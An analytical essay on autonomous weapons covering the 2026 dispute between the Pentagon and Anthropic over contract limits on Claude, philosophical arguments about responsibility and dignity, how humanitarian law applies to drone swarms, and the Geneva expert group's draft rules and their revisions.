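A supplier can also restrict autonomous weapons by writing limits into its contracts. In early 2026 such limits led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models. Claude is not a guidance system for small drones, but language models can turn a commander's order into tasks for a swarm or propose targets to a headquarters.

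Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon from a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to accept the language. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

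Amodei's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Varella reports that he considered even the most advanced models too unreliable for such weapons, and said that nobody had yet built the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers. This leaves room to accept such uses later. In simulation, language models misapplied a simple rule about watering a field, which gives his position some support, although models have improved since.

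The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but it objected to a private company deciding which lawful military operations its product could support. That objection has some merit, because a government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, and a commander needs to know that software will work during an operation. NSPM-11 later directed agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy.

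Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and formally did so on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. Varella reports that American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran during the phase-out. The government was relying on the model in combat while calling the company a risk, although removing software from military networks takes time whatever the reason.

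OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the first announcement. Under the contract wording that Varella quotes, its models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement but never uses the phrase "human control", so the Pentagon could argue that its policy does not trigger the prohibition. If the clause does refer to the directive, the Pentagon could change what the clause prohibits by rewriting the directive.

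Anthropic challenged the designation in court, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Two of the three judges found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use posed a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Judge Henderson dissented. The case was about the government's power to exclude a supplier, so the ruling doesn't settle whether AI is reliable enough to select targets.

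On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. It also says the decision conflicts with a northern California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation.

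Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). When the analysis appeared on 20 November, the rehearing request was still pending and the designation remained in force.

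## The arguments for and against new restrictions

Anthropic's terms covered only its own models, and the Pentagon could look for another supplier, but a treaty would bind every state that joined it, whoever wrote the software. The ICRC, one of the main advocates of a treaty, wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't adequately predict and those that target people, and to limit the rest, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August. Governments including Russia and the United States oppose any new binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report that Al-Monitor carried in March.

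### Whether existing law is enough

In a June 2026 paper on military AI in general, Russia argues that IHL already applies to weapons that use AI, that governments have not agreed on what "AI" means, and that restrictions would therefore be premature (Russian Federation, 2026). Russia relies heavily on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges a state to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Under Russia's approach, each state would decide for itself how people control its weapons.

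Article 36 is a weak basis for a common standard. It does not specify how to conduct a review or require states to share the results, which Russia presents as an advantage. Two governments could therefore examine the same drone and reach opposite conclusions without anyone else finding out.

The two sides propose similar methods of control. Russia's list of possible methods includes limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of an operation, as well as timely intervention and deactivation. The ICRC wants almost the same limits in a treaty. They disagree mainly about whether the limits should be binding and who decides whether they are strict enough.

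A critic can also fairly ask what a treaty would add, since the ICRC derives most of its proposed limits from existing law and says that a rigorous weapons review should already produce many of them. The ICRC answers that governments disagree about what the law requires, and that a shared text would give armies and developers some certainty. Austria made a similar point at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, warning against a "myriad of national approaches", according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

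At the same meeting, India warned against stigmatising new technologies and said that states face different security realities. Singapore argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. This objection is serious, but the ban on anti-personnel mines partly answers it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, yet the ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since states adopted it.

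### Applying the law to a group of drones

Suppose a commander sends ten drones to find and destroy tanks in 20 square kilometres of farmland. They will search for 40 minutes and choose their own targets, and jamming will probably cut their contact with the commander soon after launch. A village lies at one edge of the area.

Because nobody will be able to assess the individual targets after launch, the ICRC argues that the commander must judge at launch whether every strike the drones might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time during the 40 minutes.

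The rule of distinction is easier to apply to the tanks, because a tank will almost certainly still be a military objective in 40 minutes. The harder problem is that the software might mistake something else for a tank. If the commander expects 50 civilian vehicles and the software wrongly flags 2 percent of them, as in the earlier example, it will flag one on average. In the ICRC's view, launching an autonomous weapon is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. A government that reads the rule more loosely might treat such an error like a bomb's occasional miss.

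Proportionality depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose nine tanks are hidden in woods and a tenth stands beside a house with a family of five inside. If destroying all ten tanks counts as one attack, the expected harm averages half a civilian death per tank. If each strike counts separately, the last would kill five civilians to destroy one tank, which is much more likely to be excessive.

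Several governments, including those of Britain, France and Germany, say that commanders should weigh the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this only for strikes that belong together, such as attacks on several radars that form part of one air-defence system. Ten tanks advancing as one company might qualify, but ten that happen to be in the same district probably wouldn't. The commander's simplest solution is to keep the drones well away from the village.

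The rule on precautions is the hardest of the three to follow without a link. Attackers must do everything feasible to call off a strike that turns out to be unlawful, and the ICRC says instructions issued beforehand are not enough on their own. It also argues that an attacker can't use an autonomous weapon's limits to excuse skipping a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If pilots with fibre-optic drones could do the same job, the law may require the commander to use them. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a launch that would be unlawful for an army with plenty of pilots might be lawful for one that has run out.

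Governments disagree about when such an attack begins. The ICRC says it begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last moment anyone can apply the law. Another view is that it begins when a drone selects a tank, by which time the commander may have no contact with the drone.

A swarm can also behave in ways that no single drone's program specifies, because the drones respond to one another. Commanders could then predict the swarm's effects only as probabilities, and the ICRC concludes that complex swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. That seems too broad. Artillery shells also scatter, and gunners fire them lawfully because they know roughly how far. The important questions are whether tests have established the range of likely results and whether all of those results are acceptable. Ten drones dividing up a fixed list of tanks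 may be unpredictable in detail without endangering anyone new, but the uncertainty is far more serious if they can add targets to the list.

Giving this case to military lawyers from a dozen countries would be one way to test whether existing law is enough. If they independently reached similar answers, Russia's position would look stronger. But their governments have published conflicting views on when an attack begins and which strikes to count together, which suggests that the lawyers would disagree too. A treaty would reduce the disagreement only if its wording were more precise than the rules it supplemented.

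### Who answers for a wrongful killing

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine understands the situation and attacks for its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction. Sparrow asks who should stand trial for the attack.

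The developers designed the machine to learn and act in ways they couldn't predict. The commander sent it on a mission but did not order a massacre. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer, and a machine that could suffer might deserve the same moral concern as the soldier it replaced. Sparrow concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, and writes that to do otherwise is to "treat our enemy like vermin", so he holds that using such a weapon would be wrong.

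Sparrow's machine forms beliefs and acts on its own reasons, whereas a current drone with image-recognition software compares what its camera shows with a category that people gave it. Sparrow thinks that weapons that merely pursue a target while out of contact with their operators raise no new ethical questions. But he also compares autonomous weapons to anti-personnel mines, because the person who lays a mine doesn't decide whom it will kill. That comparison doesn't depend on advanced AI, so it is more relevant to a drone that searches for soldiers.

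Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use an analogy to child soldiers to reject the idea of a responsibility gap. A ten-year-old with a rifle may not be fully responsible for a killing, but the adults who armed and commanded the child certainly are. Giving a weapon to someone not competent to use it is negligent at best. They argue that a commander who deploys a nearly autonomous robot is in the same position as those adults, and that much of the responsibility may lie with senior officers and politicians.

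*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues more simply against Sparrow that a commander who chose to activate a weapon knowing it could make mistakes could foresee errors, even if nobody could foresee the particular one. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest instead that a high-ranking person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. The relatives of the dead would then at least know who had accepted responsibility. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty, and it would be strange to imprison a general for an error that nobody could have prevented.

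Simpson and Müller deal with such errors by asking how reliable a weapon has to be. They compare the weapon to a bridge. If a bridge with a five-tonne limit collapses under a seven-tonne truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, there may be nobody to blame.

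Applied to drones, this approach divides responsibility according to what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who would probably answer for it | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hid poor test results | Developer | Test records |
| Officials approved the drone for towns without testing it there | Officials | Review file |
| A unit used it in snow, although officials had approved it only for summer | Commander | Approval conditions and mission settings |
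| An operator ignored a clear warning on the screen | Operator | Log of the screen and commands |
| The software erred no more often than the approved standard allowed | The state, though perhaps no individual is to blame | Error rate over many strikes |

The last row is difficult because one wrong strike can't show whether a weapon met its standard. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucination doesn't show that the drug is too dangerous, so someone has to count the cases across many patients. Simpson and Müller therefore defend killer robots but also call for regulation, because a public authority must set the standard and test weapons against it.

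These replies answer Sparrow's philosophical argument fairly well, at least for current weapons, but the practical problem of proving who is responsible is harder to dismiss. Criminal courts usually need proof of intent or recklessness, and when responsibility is spread over a company, a review panel and a chain of command, each person may have a plausible excuse. A one-way drone also destroys its own records unless it transmits them first. The responsibility gap would be small if investigators could regularly establish which row of the table applied to a wrongful strike, but no public case shows that they can.

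Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the Geneva experts in March, welcomed the draft's recognition that responsibility can't pass to a machine. Russia also insists that commanders remain accountable. The principle is therefore easy to agree on, but it won't help an investigator work out who was responsible for an attack if there is no flight log.

### Whether a machine may kill a person

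Some opponents would object to machines killing people even if the machines never made a mistake. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that nobody may hand an automated process the decision to use lethal force. Human Rights Watch has argued that autonomous weapons violate human dignity by reducing people to data. An ICRC expert said in August 2026 that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

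One argument for new restrictions is that a soldier can recognise a frightened person and decide not to shoot, even when shooting would be lawful. Software cannot recognise a person in this way, so the people it targets cannot appeal for mercy.

Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* makes a version of this argument that covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians. It holds that autonomous weapons either fail to express the respect due even to an enemy or express outright disrespect. A reply with the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that autonomous weapons are no different in this way from weapons that armies already accept. Gunners, for example, kill people they never see and who can't appeal to them.

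That reply is strong against the claim that every killing requires a personal encounter. But the gunner or an officer has at least decided to fire at a particular place and time. An autonomous weapon is more like a mine, which kills whoever happens to set it off, and most states have renounced anti-personnel mines. They did so largely because mines kill civilians long after a war, so the ban doesn't prove that they accepted the argument from dignity.

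It is also debatable whether a machine decides anything. In its legal paper, the ICRC maintains that a person always makes the decision to launch a weapon and carry out an attack. Yet in its campaign paper it warns of "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines" (ICRC, June 2026). Both statements can be true if a commander decides that the drones will kill some enemy soldiers but no person chooses which ones. The main moral question is then whether this is worse than shelling a trench, where no one chooses the individual victims either.

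*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, contends that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. It rejects Sparrow's responsibility argument and a separate one by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who argue that moral reasoning does not reduce to rules a machine could follow and that machines can't act for the right reasons. A person about to die might also care more about whether the attack is justified than about the motives of the person or machine carrying it out.

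Russia rejects ethical considerations as a sufficient basis for restrictions and considers it inappropriate even to put human dignity on the agenda for talks on military AI. That goes too far, since moral revulsion has helped bring about several weapons bans. But governments can't decide where to draw the line on revulsion alone. A drone that selects a tank by itself also kills the crew, whom nobody chose individually. Taken strictly, the dignity argument would rule out that strike, although the ICRC's proposal would allow it. Error rates can't settle the matter, because the dignity argument doesn't depend on drones making mistakes.

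### Whether machines would harm fewer civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons. As Simpson and Müller summarise it, armies may use them if fewer people die than when humans do the fighting. Machines don't panic or take revenge, and an expendable drone can wait for a clearer view before firing. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, also treats a reduction in war crimes as a possible argument for these weapons.

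Russia similarly claims that AI can improve understanding of where civilians are, increase accuracy and reduce human error. In September 2026 its delegate told the preparatory meeting in Geneva that autonomous weapons already had big humanitarian advantages.

Russia's conduct in Ukraine gives little reason to believe that AI-guided drones will protect civilians better. Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026) reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 percent more casualties than the year before. Mako concludes that Russia's AI-assisted drones have undermined compliance with the law. The ICRC argues more broadly that the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought widespread devastation instead of better outcomes for civilians.

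These casualty figures are poor evidence about autonomy, however, because pilots steered most of the short-range drones and both armies were using many more of them than before. Mako also describes Russian pilots deliberately hunting civilians with fibre-optic drones, which gave them a clear picture and full control until impact. Human control doesn't protect civilians when the person in control wants to kill them. Better software wouldn't protect them either, because the same army would choose the software's targets.

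Nobody has published a fair test, which would compare attacks by pilots and machines on similar targets, under similar conditions, in armies trying to obey the law. The test would also have to count the attacks. Suppose pilots carry out 1,000 strikes and hit civilians in 4 percent of them, or 40. If autonomous drones hit civilians only 2 percent of the time but are so cheap and easy to use that the army carries out 3,000 strikes, 60 will hit civilians. The total harm would then be greater even though each strike is safer. Harm could instead fall if the drones replaced artillery, which might have done more damage.

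Simpson and Müller raise another objection to counting only total deaths. Suppose autonomous drones save ten of an army's own soldiers but kill five additional civilians. Fewer people die overall, but the army has shifted risk from its soldiers to civilians. Simpson and Müller mainly ask whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. They think some autonomous weapons could meet this standard, so their position supports Arkin's conclusion without relying on a count of total deaths.

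### What an army under attack would give up

The argument from military need is strongest when an invaded country is short of soldiers. Ukraine faces an enemy that jams its radios and has a larger population to recruit from. Every job a machine takes over may keep a Ukrainian soldier out of range of Russian drones. If Ukraine obeyed a rule that Russia ignored, more Ukrainians could die.

Much of the advantage, though, comes from software that the proposed restrictions wouldn't cover. Under the ICRC's definition, a drone that navigates by itself or locks on to a target a pilot has marked isn't an autonomous weapon. In the earlier calculation from Jajcay's records, target lock alone gave most of the improvement that perfect protection from jamming would give. The argument for letting drones choose targets depends on missions in which the link fails before the pilot finds a target, and on the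 shortage of pilots.

Even for those missions, the ICRC would let drones hunt only objects such as tanks and military radars, and only where no civilians are present. Drones could not search for soldiers on foot, or for pickup trucks and motorcycles, which civilians also use. Russian assault troops often move in these ways, so the limits would hinder Ukraine. Many front-line areas also have few civilians left, which weakens the usual reason for caution.

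Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones whose pilots were watching on video and guided them to captivity. A drone that attacked every human figure would make such surrenders impossible, and soldiers who can't surrender have a reason to keep fighting.

IHL applies the same rules to an invaded country as to its invader, because almost every government claims to be defending itself. The law takes military need into account, for instance in deciding which precautions are feasible, but need can't make an attack on civilians lawful.

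A more general version of the argument is that rivals will build these weapons anyway, so restraint only weakens a country. Simpson and Müller answer that most states gave up anti-personnel mines despite the same reasoning. That answer has been weaker since 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. The ICRC acknowledges that military powers' reluctance to disarm before their adversaries has slowed the elimination of mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably last longer if it let states that feel threatened keep the functions they need most.

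Better evidence on whether armies need autonomous drones would help both sides. Armies could record how often a drone lost its link before anyone had marked a target, and in how many of those cases more pilots, fibre-optic cable or a better radio would have saved the mission. Without such records, armies can cite "military necessity" to justify almost any degree of autonomy.

### Escalation, spread and mass killing

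Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has warned for years that autonomy removes a practical limit on killing. A hundred piloted drones attacking at once need a hundred pilots, but if the drones find their own victims, a much smaller group can launch the same attack, and the number of deaths depends mainly on how many drones the group can obtain. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst, has argued for treating large armed swarms that choose their own targets as weapons of mass destruction.

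Swarms are harder to build than this suggests, because drones that share a radio channel lose more messages as the group grows. That difficulty is only partly reassuring, because Russell's scenario doesn't require a swarm. Many drones searching separately could kill a large number of people without exchanging messages, although they would waste effort on the same targets.

Military air defences and microwave weapons can stop many drones, but most cities have neither. A defence designed for a few large drones also might not stop many small ones. An attacker would still need explosives, reliable software and a way to assemble the drones without attracting attention. Piloted drones are simpler for most armed groups, and several already use them.

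In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC warns that armed groups, criminals and terrorists could acquire autonomous weapons designed to attack people. A treaty between states wouldn't bind criminals directly. It could reduce the supply, since armed groups get many of their weapons from state arsenals and sponsors, but it would have much less effect on software and parts that anyone can buy. Useful evidence would include how often captured drones carry military targeting software rather than adapted civilian software.

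The danger of escalation applies mainly to states. If two armies deploy drones that can fire without approval along a tense border, a false detection on one side could trigger a strike, and the other side's drones might respond before any officer understood what had happened. The ICRC lists unforeseen interactions with enemy systems among the risks of these weapons. Cheap, uncrewed weapons may also make leaders more willing to use force, which *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* names as one of the main objections to autonomous weapons.

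Uncrewed weapons can also calm a crisis. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed about 150 people, which was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Leaders have less reason to retaliate for a lost drone than for a dead pilot. But this is only one case, and people made every decision in it, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if machines could fire back on their own.

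Mako cites a 4,000 percent rise in drone attacks worldwide between 2020 and 2024 as a reason to worry about an arms race. That figure includes ordinary piloted drones, so it doesn't measure the use of autonomous ones. It does show how quickly a cheap weapon can spread, which makes it plausible that autonomous drones will spread rapidly too.

Supporters of a treaty also argue that agreeing on one later would be harder. The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2019) predicted that falling prices would lead to an arms race and that autonomous weapons would arrive piecemeal, with little warning. The spread of target lock, one function at a time, fits that prediction fairly well. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva expert group, told Reuters in March 2026 that governments could be "too late" if they wait. Simpson and Müller add that people find it easier to forgo a possible gain than to give up something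 they already have.

The ICRC's preferred precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed to before armies had widely fielded such weapons. The ban supports acting early, but it is a poor guide to whether new restrictions would succeed, because blinding lasers offered armies little that other weapons didn't, whereas autonomy solves problems that soldiers face every day. Russia sees no convincing argument for such preventive restrictions.

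### People, vehicles and incoming missiles

Several of these arguments are much stronger for some targets than for others. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature.

| Target | What could change between launch and strike | How likely is confusion with civilians? |
|---|---|---|
| People | A soldier surrenders or is wounded; a civilian stops taking part in the fighting | Very likely in inhabited areas |
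| Trucks and buses carrying soldiers | The vehicle returns to civilian use | Very likely |
| Tanks, military radars and warships | Usually little, though civilians may come close | Less likely, but software still errs |
| Incoming missiles and drones | Almost nothing | Unlikely in closed airspace |

A person's legal status can change within seconds, and the signs are ambiguous. Governments disagree on what a white flag means. The ICRC reports that Belgium and France regard it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle may look much the same on a sensor as one about to raise it.

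Weapons that can't recognise surrender or injury are a greater problem in a swarm. International law forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. If one drone wounds a group of soldiers and others keep attacking anything shaped like a person, the wounded have little chance of being spared. The ICRC argues that using such weapons in this way could violate the rule even if the commander never wished to kill the wounded.

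Many earlier weapons rules protect people more strictly than objects. States banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and lasers designed to blind people but not lasers that damage equipment. The ICRC notes that such bans did not prevent armies from developing similar weapons to use against objects. It also fears that police forces would adopt autonomous weapons aimed at people. Human rights law generally allows police to use force only when strictly necessary, and that would be even harder to determine with software than whether someone is a soldier.

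The strongest objection to a ban is that it would also cover cases with very little risk to civilians, such as an attack on a trench in an evacuated area. A recognition system might one day identify surrendering soldiers there more reliably than a frightened young soldier would. A government that expects this could support a ban that is reviewed after some years. On present evidence, the case for a separate rule on targeting people is strong, because recognition is least reliable for people and its errors are hardest to correct.

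Stop Killer Robots also wants states to go beyond the text they discussed in Geneva and address weapons aimed at people, which the text leaves out. The campaign considers these weapons a critical ethical and legal issue.

Autonomous weapons are easiest to justify against incoming missiles, because nobody is aboard and defenders may have only seconds to react. Warships and armoured vehicles already carry automatic defences, usually under human supervision. Requiring separate approval of every shot would get sailors killed without protecting anyone. Sparrow's argument that someone must answer for each death hardly applies when the weapon destroys only another weapon.

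But an exemption for "defensive" weapons would be too broad. An automatic gun guarding a border is defensive, but it might shoot at refugees. IHL does not distinguish between offence and defence here, since it defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". A defensive system can also misidentify its target, as a Patriot battery did when it shot down a British Tornado in 2003. The exemption would be safer if it depended on the target and the place. It could cover systems used only against uncrewed munitions approaching a defended site, in airspace closed to civilian traffic, with an operator able to stop the system. An interceptor drone could meet those conditions, but it would no longer qualify if its owner changed the software to let it target trucks.

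## What the draft international rules say

The draft rules from Geneva do not exempt defensive systems, although they leave room to exclude "certain types of systems" later. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on them from 2024 to 2026 in a document known as the rolling text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes the weapons concerned, restates the law that applies to them, and sets out prohibitions, controls, reviews and rules on accountability. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a later version that omits several of the December provisions.

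Neither version is a treaty. Governments drafted elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so they could adopt them as a binding protocol or a political declaration, or drop them. For now, even a provision with the word "must" binds nobody unless it repeats an existing obligation. The choice of verb still shows which provisions governments might accept as duties and which only as good practice.

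### The December 2025 draft

The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons, with their integrated technology, that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator has set the target's parameters, for example by telling a drone to look only for tanks. It also counts if a unit uses it only to destroy equipment, so the word "lethal" doesn't limit the category to weapons used against people.

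| Subject | What the December draft provides | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise can't comply with IHL | No use | "Prohibited in all circumstances" |
| Weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires | No use | "Prohibited" |
| Attacks on civilians and civilian objects | None | "Prohibited" |
| Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL | None, except a few for training and countermeasures | "Shall refrain" |
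| Human judgement and control | Enough for the context to keep use lawful | "Is needed" |
| Limits on targets, time, area and engagements; deactivation | Ways of ensuring that control | "Should" |
| Design and development | Take account of the prohibitions and measures | "Must" |
| Legal review, testing, and steps against bias | Before deployment and throughout the weapon's life | "Should" |
| Individual accountability and investigation of incidents | Ensured by each state | "Must" |
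| Clear screens, guidance and training | Provided by each state | "Should" |

Most of the prohibitions repeat existing law, which already bars armies from attacking civilians with any weapon. The rule on effects is more useful because it makes the lawfulness of a launch depend on what the user can foresee. It would prohibit sending drones to hunt trucks in a town whose traffic nobody has studied, even if the same drones could lawfully hunt tanks in a desert.

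Under the December draft, states "shall refrain" from building or exporting weapons that no army could lawfully use. They must also destroy any such weapons they keep for training once they no longer need them. A treaty that restricted only use would still allow factories to build and export these weapons.

The draft only recommends the limits that would matter most to a drone unit. Under it, states "should" restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a system may carry out by itself, but it gives no figures. A commander who let drones search a whole province for a week would still have set limits on time and area. The value of the limits therefore depends on the accompanying condition that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects.

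States should also make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A drone without a working radio link could therefore comply if a timer shut it down after 30 minutes. A timer is realistic under heavy jamming, but it wouldn't protect a civilian who approached the target in the tenth minute.

Another recommendation is that a system should not be able to change its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. A drone would probably be making a significant change if it added trucks to a target list of tanks, but not if it flew around a jammer. It is less clear whether extending its search by two kilometres because the tanks have moved would count as significant.

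The draft recommends legal reviews of new weapons and of changes that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon finds and attacks targets or on its expected effects. As with the Pentagon's directive, someone would have to decide which software updates are big enough to require a review. Under the draft, tests should include realistic simulations of the places where units will use the weapon. States wouldn't have to publish the results or share their practices with each other.

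The accountability rules are worded more strongly. Responsibility can't be transferred to a machine, and states "must" have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have been unlawful. But the December draft doesn't require weapons to record or transmit what they did, and anyone investigating a strike by a one-way drone would need that information.

### What the group adopted in September

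Negotiators revised the December draft several times before they adopted the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. UNODA (2026), the United Nations' disarmament office, lists another rolling text in June, a draft report in July and a revised draft on 3 September. Statements by the Chair and delegations and a summary by Human Rights Watch show the main changes, but not the exact wording of every paragraph. The meeting records are automatic transcripts, so individual words may be wrong.

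| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the weapons | Can identify, select and engage a target without intervention | Similar, but leaves out attacks on specific targets that people have determined |
| Prohibitions on use | "It is prohibited" | Kept in some form, probably as "must not" |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | "Shall refrain" | Deleted from the draft on 3 September |
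| Design and development | "Must" take account of the rules | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard", under a "should" | Removed |
| A system changing its own mission parameters | "Should" prevent significant changes | Apparently kept, in different words |
| Legal review of new weapons | "Should" | Apparently "must", within each state's existing obligations |
| Review of modified systems | "Should" | Disputed on 3 September; outcome unclear |

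In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained why the clause on manufacture was deleted. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. In den Bosch said the subject could return in future negotiations. Without the clause, the elements mainly restrict how armies use these weapons, not what companies make and sell.

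Human Rights Watch says the final report also does not mention design and development or ethical considerations, and that negotiators narrowed the scope from international law in general to international humanitarian law (IHL) alone. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair described the scope slightly differently to a preparatory meeting, as "international law applicable in armed conflict," which many lawyers would take to include some human rights law.

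Russia called the paragraph on design redundant. Brazil answered that design is the most critical phase, because it determines whether an army can follow the other rules later. Brazil's argument is stronger for drones than for most weapons, because a commander can't add a boundary or a timer just before launch if engineers haven't built one in.

Human Rights Watch also lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the deletions. None of these words appears in the December draft. Negotiators added them to later drafts and then removed them, so on this point the adopted text is roughly the same as the December draft.

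In a debate recorded by the United Nations, Pakistan made the best case for keeping the requirements that a weapon be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It argued that a commander can judge a weapon's effects beforehand only if its behaviour is predictable and reliable, and that investigators can establish who was responsible only if they can trace and explain what it did. Russia had already objected that the terms were unclear without definitions. Türkiye said that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and asked for a qualifier such as "reasonably", which Pakistan was willing to consider. A researcher from Nottingham University proposed definitions, with traceability meaning that people can record and reconstruct a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. The practical objections therefore seem to have been resolvable. According to the Chair, the remaining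 requirement is that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects.

States were still disputing the paragraph on reviews of modified systems on 3 September. The United Nations transcript shows that the United States couldn't accept the paragraph as drafted, and that Russia wanted to delete it, arguing that an ordinary legal review already covers the matter. Britain said the paragraph tested whether the modification complied with IHL, when it should test whether an army can still use the modified weapon lawfully. Human Rights Watch doesn't list these reviews among the deletions, so they may have survived in altered form.

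The limit on changing mission parameters appears to have survived too. On 4 September Human Rights Watch (2026) described it as an assurance that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters. According to the United Nations, Türkiye stated for the record that evening that the limit did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a person had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Self-protection is controversial, unlike navigation, because a drone that attacks a gun firing at it has selected a target its operator may never have considered.

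Some changes of verb had little effect on states' duties. On 3 September Russia proposed replacing "it is prohibited" with "must not", and Norway, which opposed the change, conceded that the meaning was more or less the same. The wording on legal reviews changed from "should" to "must", but only in accordance with each state's own obligations. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated that the "must" paragraphs apply to each state only so far as existing law already binds it. On this reading, a government could accept every "must" in the text without changing what it does.

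The Chair and Türkiye also both referred to "control and human judgement", in which "human" no longer describes "control", whereas in the December phrase it did.

### What "or" changes in a definition

The GGE changed its description of the weapons several times. The November 2024 wording covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Negotiators dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December, according to law professor Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026).

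A US Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S.4697), goes much further. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 8 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention or communication. The table applies each definition literally, assuming that a person does whatever the software doesn't.

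| What the software does by itself | GGE, November 2024 | Pentagon directive | GGE, December 2025 | S.4697 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only identifies | No | No | No | Autonomous |
| Only engages | No | No | No | Autonomous |
| Identifies and engages | Autonomous | No | No | Autonomous |
| Selects and engages | Autonomous | Autonomous | No | Autonomous |
| Identifies, selects and engages | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

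With "or", a single automated function is enough, so the bill's definition covers a drone with target lock and even a weapon whose software only points out possible tanks to an operator. With "and", a government might avoid the definition by giving a person a token part in one function. For example, an operator could confirm that every object on a screen was a tank, then let the drone select which ones to destroy.

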